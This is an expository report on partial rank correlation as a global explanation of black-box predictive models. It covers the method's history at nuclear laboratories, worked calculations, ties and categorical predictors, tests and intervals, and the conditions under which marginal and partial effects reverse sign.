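# Partial rank correlation as a global explanation of predictive models, and why marginal and partial effects can differ in sign

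## Correlation, adjustment and the explanation of black-box models

The partial rank correlation coefficient (PRCC) measures, on a scale from −1 to +1, how a model's output moves with one input after adjusting for the others. Researchers at American nuclear laboratories developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to study computer simulations, and analysts have since applied it to machine-learning models.

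A predictive model takes a row of predictors, such as a loan applicant's income, debt and age, and returns an output, such as an estimated chance of repayment. The output is distinct from the outcome, which is whether the applicant actually repays. Some models are simple enough to read. In a linear formula, for example, the coefficient on debt already explains the role of debt. Random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, and neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, often predict better, but nobody can read the role of debt from their internal numbers. Such models are usually called black boxes. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) applies the term even to models whose workings are open to inspection but too complex for a person to follow.

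An analyst can still run a black box on chosen inputs and record the outputs. The partial rank correlation coefficient (PRCC) is meant to summarize those records with one signed number per predictor. The number should be positive if the output tends to rise with the predictor, negative if it tends to fall, and larger in size the more dependable the pattern.

### Global explanations and the missing sign

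A local explanation concerns a single case, such as why a lender's model rejected one applicant. A regulator who wants to know how debt counts across all applicants needs a global explanation, which describes the model over a whole set of inputs. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, has long used the same two terms. A local method examines the model at one point, typically by taking the slope of the output with respect to each input, while a global method covers the inputs' whole range.

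Local and global measures of influence can disagree even for a very small function. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, use the example Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, where every input lies between 0 and 1. With all four inputs at 0.1, the slope in X₄ is 1 and the slope in X₁ is 0.2, so X₄ looks five times as influential. If X₁ is raised to 0.9, its slope becomes 1.8, and it looks more influential than X₄. Afful and Gordillo (2026), in *The Curse of Black Sigatoka*, found a similar disagreement in a model of a fungal disease of bananas. Near their baseline settings, the rate at which new leaves enter the plantation had almost no effect on the amount of infected leaf. When they varied all the settings together and computed partial rank correlation coefficients (PRCCs), that rate was one of the two strongest positive influences.

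Many global methods measure the size of an input's effect but not its direction. Sobol' indices attribute a share of the output's variance to each input. For the function a − b, with a and b independent and of equal variance, each input's share is one half, although increasing a raises the output and increasing b lowers it. The Morris method averages the absolute changes in the output as inputs move one at a time, which discards their sign. Permutation importance, common in machine learning, measures how much a model's accuracy falls when an analyst shuffles one predictor's column, so it does not show direction either.

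A flood model in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) shows what is lost when a sensitivity score has no sign. The model computes how far a river rises above a dyke. From 100 runs, Iooss and Lemaître estimated that the river's flow accounts for 0.28 of the variance in this overflow and the height of the dyke for 0.26. The scores are nearly equal, even though more flow increases the overflow and each extra metre of dyke reduces it by a metre. One reason to leave the sign out is that an unsigned score can register an effect that rises and then falls, which has no single direction.

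### Correlation, ranks and residuals

The Pearson correlation between two columns x and y measures how closely they follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. Take inputs 1, 2, 3 with outputs 2, 3, 7. The deviations from the averages are −1, 0, 1 and −2, −1, 3, the sum of their products is 5, and r = 5/√(2 × 14) ≈ 0.94. A value of +1 means a perfect rising line, −1 a perfect falling one.

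Requiring a straight-line relation is often too strict. Inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 with outputs 1, 10, 100, 1000 have a Pearson correlation of only 0.82, although the output rises at every step. A relation that always rises or always falls is monotonic, and ranks are the usual way to detect one. The rank transform replaces each value with its position in sorted order, starting from 1 for the smallest, and gives tied values their average position, so 30, 10, 10, 50 becomes 3, 1.5, 1.5, 4. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. In the first example, the outputs become 1, 2, 3, 4, and the correlation is exactly 1. Spearman's correlation between one predictor and the model output, with no adjustment for anything else, is called the bivariate rank correlation.

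Ranking discards distances, so an output that climbs from 1 to 1000 looks the same as one that climbs from 1 to 4. It also works poorly on columns with few distinct values. Marino, Hogue and colleagues (2008), in *A methodology for performing global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in systems biology*, warn that an input restricted to a small set of integers produces too many ties and yields poor correlations. Simulation studies can often avoid such inputs, but they are common in machine-learning data, where a yes/no predictor has only two distinct ranks however many rows there are.

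PRCC also uses linear regression, which fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared errors. For the three points above, the line is y = −1 + 2.5x. It predicts 1.5, 4 and 6.5 where the actual outputs are 2, 3 and 7, and the differences, 0.5, −1 and 0.5, are the residuals. The residuals have zero correlation with the predictor, because subtracting the fitted line removes the predictor's linear effect. (Here, multiplying the predictor's deviations from its mean by the residuals and adding the results gives −1 × 0.5 + 0 × −1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.) The same holds for each predictor when a regression has several. PRCC relies on this property and applies it to ranks. It regresses a ranked predictor and the ranked output on the other ranked predictors, then correlates the two sets of residuals.

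### Marginal and partial effects

Suppose four people apply to a lender that scores applicants by the formula 2 × income − debt, with both predictors in units of $20,000.

| Applicant | Debt | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The marginal effect of a predictor is its unadjusted association with the output. For debt it is positive, with a bivariate rank correlation between debt and score of about +0.45. The partial effect is the change in the output when the predictor changes and the others stay fixed. For debt it is negative, because one more unit of debt at the same income always lowers the score by one point. The PRCC of debt on these four rows is −1. Both signs are correct, and they differ because people with larger debts in this group mostly have larger incomes, and income raises the score more than debt lowers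 it.

Throughout this report, "marginal" has its statistical meaning, which is that the other variables are ignored. But economists commonly use "marginal effect" for the slope in one variable with the others held constant, which this report calls the partial effect. An economist would therefore say that the marginal effect of debt on this score is −1.

A partial effect can also vary from row to row, while a global coefficient summarizes it in one value. In Qian and Mahdi's function, raising X₂ by 0.1 adds 0.1 × X₃ to the output, so it has no effect when X₃ is zero. If X₃ could be negative, the direction of the effect would vary too.

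### The model, the data and the world

"Does debt lower the score?" sounds like one question, but a reader may have any of three things in mind.

An analyst can find out what the model does by running it. If an applicant's debt rises by one unit and income stays the same, the score falls by one. The formula is short enough to work this out without data, and for a black box, an analyst can make the same comparison by feeding in altered rows.

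The correlation between debt and score depends on who applied. Among applicants A to D, larger debts go with higher scores, but the relationship could be reversed among four other people scored by the same formula. If the analyst replaces the scores with a record of who repaid, the correlation describes the borrowers rather than the model.

Whether borrowing more would make a given person less likely to repay is a causal question about the world. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that a predictive model alone cannot answer it, even if its predictions are perfect, because the influence may run in either direction. Debt can lead to missed payments, and missed payments can lead to further borrowing. Answering the question requires extra assumptions, such as a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which.

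The choice of rows also affects what an explanation describes. In a designed sample, the analyst generates the rows, usually drawing each predictor independently of the rest. An observed sample consists of real records and keeps the correlations between their predictors. Independent draws separate the predictors cleanly, but they also produce applicants with tiny incomes and enormous debts, who may be unlike any in the model's training data. Scholbeck and colleagues partly accept the defence that the outputs for such rows are still accurate reports of what the model computes, but they question how useful an explanation is where the model no longer reflects any real phenomenon. That seems to depend on the purpose. Someone auditing a model that will have to score unusual applicants needs those outputs, whereas someone trying to learn about borrowers should give them little weight.

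### From reactor safety to machine learning

PRCC comes from the study of simulation codes, which compute the behaviour of a physical system from uncertain inputs. A Los Alamos document of the mid-1970s, *Report on the application of statistical techniques*, presented the coefficient as a measure of sensitivity, along with two new plans for choosing the inputs of each run. One of these plans, Latin hypercube sampling, became the standard sampling method for use with PRCC. McKay, Beckman and Conover described it in 1979 in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*. The plan divides the range of each input into as many equally probable intervals as there are runs, draws one value from each interval, and pairs the values of different inputs at random.

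Much of the later development took place at Sandia National Laboratories, often for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Iman, Shortencarier and Johnson gave the Commission software that computed PRCCs for up to 50 inputs and 100 runs in *A FORTRAN 77 Program and User's Guide* (1985). Iman and Helton compared competing techniques in *A Comparison of Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques for Computer Models* (1985), and Saltelli and Marivoet tested a range of such measures on models of radioactive-waste disposal in *Non-parametric statistics in sensitivity analysis for model output* (1990). Waste disposal remained a central use. Most of the examples in *Survey of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) come from a model with 31 uncertain inputs that supported the 1996 application to certify the Waste Isolation Pilot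 Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico.

Epidemiologists had a similar problem because their models were large and had poorly known parameters. Blower and Dowlatabadi (1994), in *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis of Complex Models of Disease Transmission*, applied the approach to models of HIV, and Marino and colleagues later gave systems biologists a full procedure and working code. PRCC is now routine in these fields. Fatoyinbo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A mathematical model of HPAI transmission between dairy cattle and wild birds*, use it to find which parameters govern the spread of avian influenza. *Drought dynamics explain once in a century yellow fever virus outbreak* (2026) applies it to 26 parameters over 1,000 simulated settings, and *Modelling tuberculosis transmission dynamics in Malaysia* (2026) to seven parameters over 2,000. It is also used outside infectious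 disease, as in *Improving treatment outcomes in Ghana with agent-based model* (2026), which concerns how diabetes patients manage their own treatment.

Like the computer models studied in sensitivity analysis, a trained machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs. Scholbeck and colleagues argue from this resemblance that interpretable machine learning, the field that tries to explain such models, is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that it developed largely without crediting the older work. Their main example is a decomposition, dating back to Hoeffding in 1948, that writes a function as a sum of terms that depend on one input, then on pairs of inputs, and so on. Sobol' based his variance shares on it in 1990. Machine-learning researchers, who call the decomposition functional ANOVA, later redeveloped the approach as partial dependence, which plots the average output as one predictor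 takes each of its values in turn. Scholbeck and colleagues also find parallels in ablation analysis, which changes a configuration one step at a time much as older one-factor-at-a-time designs did, and in the grouping of inputs, which is recent in machine learning but decades old in sensitivity analysis.

The claim of priority is hard to dispute because the mathematics is shared. It is less clear how much machine learning lost by neglecting sensitivity analysis, and borrowing has gone both ways. The paper credits machine learning with handling correlated predictors better and calls sensitivity analysis immature on that subject. It also classes partial correlation as a regression-based method and describes such methods as restricted to models learned from data. That is hard to reconcile with the history above, since the Sandia program fitted its regressions to runs of physical simulators.

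That origin matters when PRCC is applied to machine learning. Marino and colleagues recommend PRCC for monotonic relations "as long as little to no correlation exists between the inputs". An analyst running a simulation can meet that condition by drawing the inputs independently, but a lender's records usually fail it because income and debt rise together.

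## How a partial rank correlation is calculated from a model's inputs and outputs

The PRCC calculation is the same whether an analyst generates the input rows or takes them from a lender's files. The analyst runs the model on every row, adds the outputs to the table as a new column, and ranks each column separately. The two regressions and the correlation of their residuals use only these ranks.

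In symbols, let R_j be the ranks of predictor j and R_y the ranks of the output. The regressions predict them as

R̂_j = c₀ + Σ c_p R_p  and  R̂_y = b₀ + Σ b_p R_p

where both sums run over every predictor p except j. Then

PRCC_j = corr(R_j − R̂_j, R_y − R̂_y).

The second regression leaves out predictor j because including it would remove the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Each predictor needs its own pair of regressions. In *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis in Age Stratified Epidemic Models*, Vizi, Korir and colleagues (2025) studied 136 rates of contact between age groups, which would require 272 regressions for each output of their epidemic model.

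### Six rows by hand

An example model computes 2Z − 1.1X for six rows of data. X and Z each take the values 1 to 6 once, so their values are also their ranks.

| Row | X | Z | Output | Rank of output | Residual of X | Residual of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 3 | −1.26 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.57 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4.7 | 5 | −0.91 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.91 | −1.06 |
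| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | −0.57 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | 4 | 1.26 | −0.83 |

In row 1, Z has rank 2, so the first regression predicts a rank of 0.6 + 0.829 × 2 = 2.26 for X. The actual rank is 1, so the residual is −1.26. The second regression predicts a rank of 0.4 + 0.886 × 2 = 2.17 for the output. The actual rank is 3, so the residual is 0.83. The two residuals have opposite signs in all six rows. Their products add up to −4.34, and their squares add up to 5.49 for X and 3.77 for the output, so the PRCC of X is −4.34/√(5.49 × 3.77), or about −0.95. Without the adjustment, the rank correlation between X and the output is +0.486, so the sign reverses, as it did for debt among the four loan applicants.

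The model lowers its output by exactly 1.1 for each extra unit of X, so the partial correlation of the raw values is −1. The partial rank correlation is not −1 because ranking discards the distances between values. The outputs 2.9 and 3.4 are 0.5 apart and the outputs 4.7 and 6.5 are 1.8 apart, but each pair differs by one rank, so the ranks of the output no longer follow an exact linear formula in X and Z.

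Running the regressions on raw values and ranking the residuals afterwards would bring back the −1, but it calculates a different statistic. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a study of gene-editing experiments, explains that the two orders disagree when the control variable has a curved relation with the outcome. Its data had such a relation, and the study retired several of its own scripts because they ranked the residuals instead of the raw values.

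Suppose the output for the six rows is a log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers add up evidence. A second version of the software outputs the odds instead, which are e raised to the log-odds. Both versions put the rows in the same order, so ranking first gives a PRCC of −0.95 for both. Regressing first and ranking later gives −1 for the log-odds and −0.54 for the odds. Ranking first keeps the coefficient the same under any change of scale that preserves order, which is useful for black boxes because the choice between log-odds, odds and probability is often arbitrary.

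### Shortcuts from the correlation table

With a single control variable, the analyst can skip the regressions and work from three correlations:

PRCC = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Here x is the ranked predictor, y the ranked output and z the ranked control. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between the two ranks in a row and n is the number of rows. X and Z differ by one rank in every row, so Σd² is 6 and r_xz = 1 − 36/210 = 0.829. For X and the output, Σd² is 18 and the correlation is 0.486. For Z and the output, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 0.886. The numerator is then 0.486 − 0.829 × 0.886 = −0.248, the denominator is 0.260, and the ratio is −0.95 as before. Swapping X and Z gives a PRCC of +0.99 for Z.

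The formula also lets users calculate PRCC in software that has no function for it. The CBU statistics Wiki's *How do I produce nonparametric Spearman partial correlations using SPSS?* explains how to compute a table of Spearman correlations, relabel it as Pearson correlations, and pass it to SPSS's ordinary partial-correlation routine.

For many predictors, the equivalent shortcut is to invert the whole correlation matrix. Let D be the inverse of the matrix of rank correlations among all the predictors and the output, and let d_ij be its entry in row i and column j. Harigaya and Parker (2017), in the *Erratum* to their study of yeast genes, write the partial correlation between columns i and j as

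−d_ij / (√d_ii √d_jj).

In the six-row example, the entries of D are 36.1 for X with itself, 52.5 for the output with itself, and 41.6 for X with the output. The PRCC of X is therefore −41.6/√(36.1 × 52.5), which is again −0.95. A single matrix inversion gives the PRCCs of all the predictors.

The inverse does not exist if one predictor column is an exact linear combination of others. Some programs then substitute a pseudoinverse, a generalization of the inverse that exists for every matrix. *Supervised and covariate-adjusted dimension reduction for prediction and visualization using microbiome data* does this. The program then returns a number even where the data cannot determine the partial correlation. If two columns are identical, no row shows what happens when one changes and the other stays fixed, so a missing result would be more informative. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude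 in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* instead omitted the intervals it could not calculate for a dataset of 24 rows with redundant controls.

Too few rows cause a related failure that is harder to notice. Marino and colleagues give k + 1 as the minimum number of rows for k varied inputs, although they advise using many more. With only k + 1 rows, the residuals from the regressions can vary in only one independent direction. The two columns of residuals are therefore multiples of each other, and every coefficient is exactly +1 or −1 regardless of the model, unless a column of residuals is all zeros. Marino and colleagues recommend increasing the sample until the most important inputs and their order stop changing.

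Some statisticians would replace the linear regressions. *Probability-Scale Residuals in HIV/AIDS Research* (2018) says that Spearman's partial correlation is traditionally defined by substituting rank correlations into Pearson's formula, and proposes another definition. Its method models the distribution of each variable given the controls, then scores each row by the probability of a lower value minus the probability of a higher one. The paper argues that the correlation between the two columns of scores corresponds directly to Spearman's correlation in the population. This method requires the analyst to choose and justify two more models.

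### Designed and observed rows

Suppose an analyst uses Latin hypercube sampling to generate five rows of inputs for a lender's model. The model takes incomes from 0 to $100,000 and debts from 0 to $50,000, and all values are equally likely. The analyst divides income into five bands of $20,000 and debt into five bands of $10,000, then draws one value from each band. The incomes might be $13,000, $34,000, $47,000, $71,000 and $92,000, and the debts $4,000, $17,000, $22,000, $38,000 and $45,000. The analyst then shuffles the debts before pairing them with the incomes, so the applicant who earns $13,000 might owe $38,000.

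Plain random sampling also keeps the two predictors independent, but it covers their ranges less evenly. Five random incomes fall into five different bands only about 4% of the time. Iooss and Lemaître recommend Latin hypercube sampling because this makes sensitivity measures more accurate. In *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, Helton and Davis (2001) compared the two methods on test functions, using ten samples of 100 rows for each. The estimated distribution of the output tended to be more stable with Latin hypercube samples.

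Randomly shuffled columns can still be correlated in a particular sample. With 100 rows, two independent columns have a correlation beyond ±0.1 about a third of the time. Helton and Davis therefore used a pairing method by Iman and Conover, which rearranges the values within columns until the correlations are close to zero. An analyst could also use this method to give the generated incomes and debts the rank correlation found in the lender's files. Very poor applicants with very large debts would then be rarer, but the effects of income and debt would be harder to separate than with independent draws.

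Designed rows also depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. For an input that spans several orders of magnitude, Marino and colleagues suggest sampling on a logarithmic scale, because uniform draws on the ordinary scale almost never produce small values. Taking logarithms after the draw would not help, because it leaves the ranks unchanged. Vizi and colleagues wanted every generated epidemic to be able to spread, so they left contacts at home unchanged and sampled reductions in all other contacts, up to the limit at which each infected person would infect one other on average. An analyst who has this kind of knowledge can exclude many absurd rows before running the model.

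An analyst who uses observed rows doesn't have to make these decisions. The analyst passes existing records to the model and stores the model's outputs, not the recorded outcomes. The combinations of input values are realistic because they occurred, and common kinds of applicant have more influence on the result than rare ones. But the sample contains only as many rows as the lender has customers, and if nearly everyone with a large debt also has a large income, only a few rows can help separate the effects of debt and income.

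The two kinds of sample also differ in what the adjustment does to a coefficient. Marino and colleagues show the designed case with the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of prey (Q) and predators (P):

dQ/dt = αQ − βQP  
dP/dt = −σP + δQP

Prey multiply at rate α and predators eat them at rate β. Predators die at rate σ, and δ sets how fast they reproduce on the prey they catch. Starting from 10 prey and 5 predators, Marino and colleagues ran the model on a Latin hypercube sample of 1,000 rows. They varied β and σ widely and the other two rates only slightly, and took the number of prey on day 9 as the output. For predator mortality σ, the three correlations were:

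| Measure | Correlation of σ with prey on day 9 |
|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.52 |
| Spearman | −0.65 |
| PRCC | −0.73 |

The first increase in size comes from ranking, which straightens a curved relation. The second comes from removing the scatter that the other three rates add to the output. When the predictors are uncorrelated, r_xz in the one-control formula is zero, and the formula reduces to r_xy/√(1 − r_yz²). The denominator is at most 1, so the adjustment cannot shrink the coefficient or change its sign. The same holds with several controls. If the sampled rates were exactly uncorrelated, the change from −0.65 to −0.73 implies that the other three rates account for about a fifth of the variance in the ranked output.

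The coefficient is negative on day 9, even though one would expect prey to benefit when predators die faster. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, and a change in predator mortality shifts the timing of the cycles as well as their height, so the coefficient could be positive on another day.

In an observed sample, adjustment can shrink a coefficient as well as enlarge it. Harigaya and Parker (2017), in *The link between adjacent codon pairs and mRNA stability*, studied measurements on yeast genes rather than the outputs of a model, but the calculation is the same. They asked whether genes containing any of 17 sequences that slow protein production also have mRNA that breaks down faster. In one dataset, the rank correlation between having such a sequence and the rate of mRNA decay was 0.36. It fell to 0.13 after they adjusted for four other features of the genes, including length and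 chemical composition. The correlation with the rate at which cells make the mRNA went from −0.23 to 0.00. Genes with these sequences tend to differ in the other features too, so adjusting for those features removed much of the original association.

### Ties, indicators and categories

Averaging is only one way to rank tied values. In an example from *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions* (Chetverikov and Wilhelm, 2023), the four largest of ten values are tied, and each could receive the lowest available rank (7), the highest (10), or the average (8.5). Chetverikov and Wilhelm found that the choice can change the conclusions of a real study, and they see no substantive reason to prefer one convention. PRCC software generally averages, which at least makes results comparable.

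Ties affect the result because they determine how far apart the ranks of different values are. Suppose a column counts missed payments, and 90 of 100 applicants have none, eight have one, and two have two. If tied applicants get the average of their ranks, the ranks are 45.5, 94.5 and 99.5, and the step from none to one is almost ten times as large as the step from one to two. If they get the highest of their ranks instead, the ranks are 90, 98 and 100, and the first step is four times as large as the second. Both ratios depend on how common each count is among the applicants, not on how the model treats missed payments.

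This problem doesn't affect a yes/no predictor. Its two ranks are a linear rescaling of 0 and 1, so ranking the column leaves its correlations unchanged under every convention for ties. But in a large sample with no tied outputs, its bivariate rank correlation with the output cannot exceed 0.87 when half the rows are "yes", or 0.52 when a tenth are, even if every "yes" row has a higher output than every "no" row. A rare indicator with a decisive effect can therefore look weak beside a continuous predictor. Marino and colleagues hold inputs that have few values fixed while the others vary. For a yes/no predictor, that would mean analyzing the "yes" and "no" rows separately.

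The output can have ties as well. A decision tree with eight leaves returns at most eight different values, and a classifier that reports only "approve" or "reject" returns two. Most classifiers calculate a score before assigning a label, and ranking the score keeps far more information than ranking the label.

Predictors with several unordered categories, such as region, need more care. The documentation of *pcc*, a function for computing PRCCs in the statistical language R, states that it "cannot be used with categorical inputs". Numbering the regions 1, 2 and 3 would let the program run, but the result would depend on the order of the numbering. The usual solution is to use a separate yes/no indicator for each region except one, which becomes the reference category. A full set of indicators would add up to 1 in every row, so one column would be redundant.

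The choice of reference category can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a model ranks two applicants from the north 1 and 2, two from the south 3 and 4, and two from the west 5 and 6. The bivariate rank correlation between the south indicator and the output is zero, because the southern applicants hold the middle ranks. If the north is the reference, the analysis adjusts for the west indicator, and the PRCC of the south indicator is +0.85. If the west is the reference, it is −0.85. Both are correct, since southern applicants rank above northern ones and below western ones. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a table entry such as "south: +0.85" unless the table names the reference.

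### Tests and intervals

A different set of rows would have given a somewhat different PRCC. To judge whether a coefficient could be zero apart from such chance variation, Marino and colleagues use the statistic

T = γ √[(N − 2 − p) / (1 − γ²)]

where γ is the PRCC, N the number of rows and p the number of predictors adjusted for. If there is no remaining association, T approximately follows Student's t distribution with N − 2 − p degrees of freedom. For the six-row example, p is 1, there are three degrees of freedom, and T is −5.6. A value at least that far from zero, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time by chance.

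The count p excludes the predictor under study, so with six inputs p is 5. Vizi and colleagues write the degrees of freedom as N − 2 − K, where K elsewhere in the paper is the total number of parameters, one more than p. This makes no practical difference with their 10,000 rows, but in the six-row example it would raise the probability from about 1% to 4.5%.

For an interval, the analyst can use Fisher's transform, which stretches the scale near −1 and +1 so that the estimate varies more evenly:

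z = ½ ln[(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)]

The transformed value has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3 − p). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95% interval. For the predator–prey coefficient of −0.73, with 1,000 rows and three controls, the interval runs from −0.76 to −0.70, and for the six-row coefficient, from −0.997 to −0.46. Marino and colleagues use the same transform to test whether two coefficients differ, dividing the difference between their z values by a combined standard error. This test suits coefficients from two separate sets of runs, but it doesn't account for the dependence between coefficients for two predictors calculated from the same runs.

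Both methods were derived for normally distributed measurements, which ranks are not. A row's rank depends on all the other rows, so it would change in a new sample. Chetverikov and Wilhelm prove that the usual standard errors for a regression of ranks on ranks omit this variation, and that a larger sample does not correct the error. The resulting confidence intervals can be too narrow or too wide. In the simplest case, with no ties or controls, the usual formula is correct when the two variables are independent. A test of whether any association exists is therefore more reliable than a confidence interval for a strong association.

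They recommend either a corrected formula or the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by reusing the existing one. To bootstrap a PRCC, the analyst draws N rows at random from the table of raw predictors and outputs, allowing repeats, then ranks the new table and recalculates the coefficient. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The model does not have to run again, because its outputs are already in the table. Each new table must be ranked afresh, because Chetverikov and Wilhelm show that drawing rows from a table of finished ranks gives invalid results. Their proof concerns the slope of a regression with unranked controls, so applying it to PRCC is reasonable but unproved.

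A permutation test instead shuffles the predictor to see what coefficients chance alone would produce. Harigaya and Parker did this 10,000 times for each coefficient and counted how often the shuffled data gave a larger one. Their weakest adjusted association between the sequences and the rate of decay had a coefficient of 0.04, with a p-value of 0.0038 by shuffling and 0.0075 by formula. The second value is about twice the first, as one would expect if they counted larger coefficients in only one direction. But shuffling a predictor also breaks its correlation with the controls, so the shuffled data differ from the real data in more than the association being tested.

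The formulas and the ordinary bootstrap treat rows as independent draws, but the rows of a Latin hypercube sample are not independent, because each band of an input's range can supply only one value. A more direct check is to generate several complete samples, run the model on each, and see how much the PRCC varies. This can take too long for simulations that need hours per run, but a trained machine-learning model can usually process another thousand rows in seconds.

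A deterministic model always returns the same output for the same row, so none of these methods measures noise in the model. In the six-row example, an extra unit of X lowers the output by 1.1 in every row. The interval from −0.997 to −0.46 reflects only how the coefficient might have differed with another set of six rows. Helton and Davis point out that deterministic models violate the assumptions behind formal significance tests, and they regard such tests as only "one form of guidance" on whether an input matters. Significance also depends on the number of rows, which the analyst controls. For the same model and the same coefficient of 0.02, the result is far from significant with 1,000 rows, but T is about 6 with 100,000 rows.

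The interval also treats the trained model as fixed. A random forest trained on another year's applicants, or on the same applicants with a different random seed, may score the same row differently. To measure how much the PRCC depends on training, an analyst has to retrain the model several times on resampled training data and calculate the coefficient for each version. If linear regression on the ranks removes only part of another predictor's influence, adding rows doesn't correct the error. The interval narrows around the wrong value, which may even have the wrong sign.

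## Why the marginal and partial effects of a predictor can have opposite signs

Debt in the four-applicant loan example and X in the six-row example each had a positive bivariate rank correlation with the output but a negative PRCC. Each predictor lowers the output but rises with a stronger predictor that raises it. The one-control formula gives the exact point at which this association between predictors reverses the sign.

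### The reversal condition

The denominator of the formula is positive, so the PRCC has the same sign as the numerator:

r_xy − r_xz r_yz

The product r_xz r_yz is the correlation that x and y would have if z accounted for their whole association. The marginal and partial effects have opposite signs if and only if this product has the same sign as r_xy and is larger in magnitude, that is, 0 < r_xy < r_xz r_yz or r_xz r_yz < r_xy < 0 (Shimono, 2026, *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube*). In the six-row example, r_xy is 0.486 and the product is 0.734, so the partial effect is negative.

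Shimono also shows that the partial correlation measures where r_xy falls within the range that r_xz and r_yz allow. For the three correlations to be consistent, r_xy must lie within √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)] of the product r_xz r_yz. The partial correlation rises linearly from −1 at the bottom of this interval to 0 in the middle and +1 at the top. For the six rows, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.99, so the correlation between X and the output had to be positive whatever the direction of X's own effect. The actual value of 0.486 is close to the bottom of the interval, which is why the PRCC is −0.95.

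No correlation exceeds 1 in size, so the product cannot be larger in size than either of its factors. A single control can therefore reverse a coefficient only if its correlations with the predictor and with the output are both larger in size than r_xy. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (Knaeble and Dutter, 2015) uses this fact to rule out reversals. Across 155 countries, an index of human development has a correlation of 0.91 with average cholesterol. Meat consumption has a correlation of 0.82 with development and 0.81 with cholesterol. The product of these two correlations is 0.66, which is less than 0.91, so adjusting for meat consumption cannot make the association negative.

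They point to a similar argument in the debate over smoking. R. A. Fisher had suggested that people's constitution might explain both their smoking and their lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied that any such factor would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, and that nobody had found one.

For several controls, Knaeble and Dutter replace the two correlations with multiple correlations. A multiple correlation is the correlation between a variable and its best linear prediction from a set of others. If the product of x's and y's multiple correlations with the controls is smaller than |r_xy|, then no subset of those controls can reverse the sign.

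Checking the controls one at a time can miss a sign change that occurs when adjusting for all of them together. Knaeble and Dutter construct four rows of data in which two controls are each almost uncorrelated with both x and y, yet adjusting for both changes the coefficient of x from about 0.5 to −1. Each control is nearly the negative of the other, and their sum, though small, has a correlation of about 0.87 with x and with y. In another example, adjusting for either control alone changes the coefficient from 0.5 to −1, but adjusting for both changes it to +1.

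A partial coefficient therefore depends on which predictors are controlled for. To learn what a model does, the analyst should include every predictor the model uses. If income influences the score but is left out of the calculation, the PRCC of debt still includes part of the effect of income.

### How other predictors enter the marginal effect

In a linear model, it is possible to see exactly how much of a predictor's marginal effect comes from the others. Suppose the output is

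f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_k x_k

and each predictor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The covariance of x_j with itself is then 1, and its covariance with another predictor x_i is their correlation r_ij. Adding up the terms gives

cov(x_j, f) = b_j + Σ b_i r_ij

where the sum runs over every predictor i except j. The marginal association is the predictor's own coefficient plus the other coefficients, each weighted by its predictor's correlation with x_j. Dividing by the standard deviation of the output turns the covariance into a correlation and leaves the sign alone. The sign reverses when the sum opposes b_j and is larger in size.

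Shimono applies the same identity to 186 team seasons in a Japanese baseball league, with a regression that predicts a team's final rank from the runs it scored and the runs it allowed. Rank 1 is the champion, so negative coefficients are good. In standardized units, the coefficient is −0.752 for runs scored and +0.790 for runs allowed. The two kinds of runs have a correlation of 0.423, and the correlation between runs scored and rank is therefore

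−0.752 + 0.423 × 0.790 = −0.418.

Teams that scored more also tended to allow more, which hides almost half of the benefit of scoring. With these coefficients, teams that scored more would finish lower on average only if the correlation between the two predictors exceeded 0.95. Statisticians use the term suppression for such weakened and reversed associations.

With many predictors, the signs can differ even if no single correlation is large. Suppose x₁ has a coefficient of −0.5, and ten other predictors each have a coefficient of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2 with x₁. Together, the ten add 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the covariance of x₁ with the output, which is then −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1.

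The identity has a more general form that does not require a linear model. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls it Cochran's formula. Take the slope of y on x when x is the only predictor in the regression, and compare it with the slope when z is included as well:

slope of x alone = slope of x with z included + (slope of z on x) × (slope of y on z with x included)

This is algebra, so it holds for any three columns of numbers, including the ranks of a random forest's inputs and outputs. In that case, the slopes describe lines fitted to the forest's output, not coefficients inside the forest.

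### An exact case

Let X and Z be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and let the output be Z − 0.5X. Raising X by one unit while Z stays the same lowers the output by 0.5. But the covariance of X with the output is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the marginal effect is positive.

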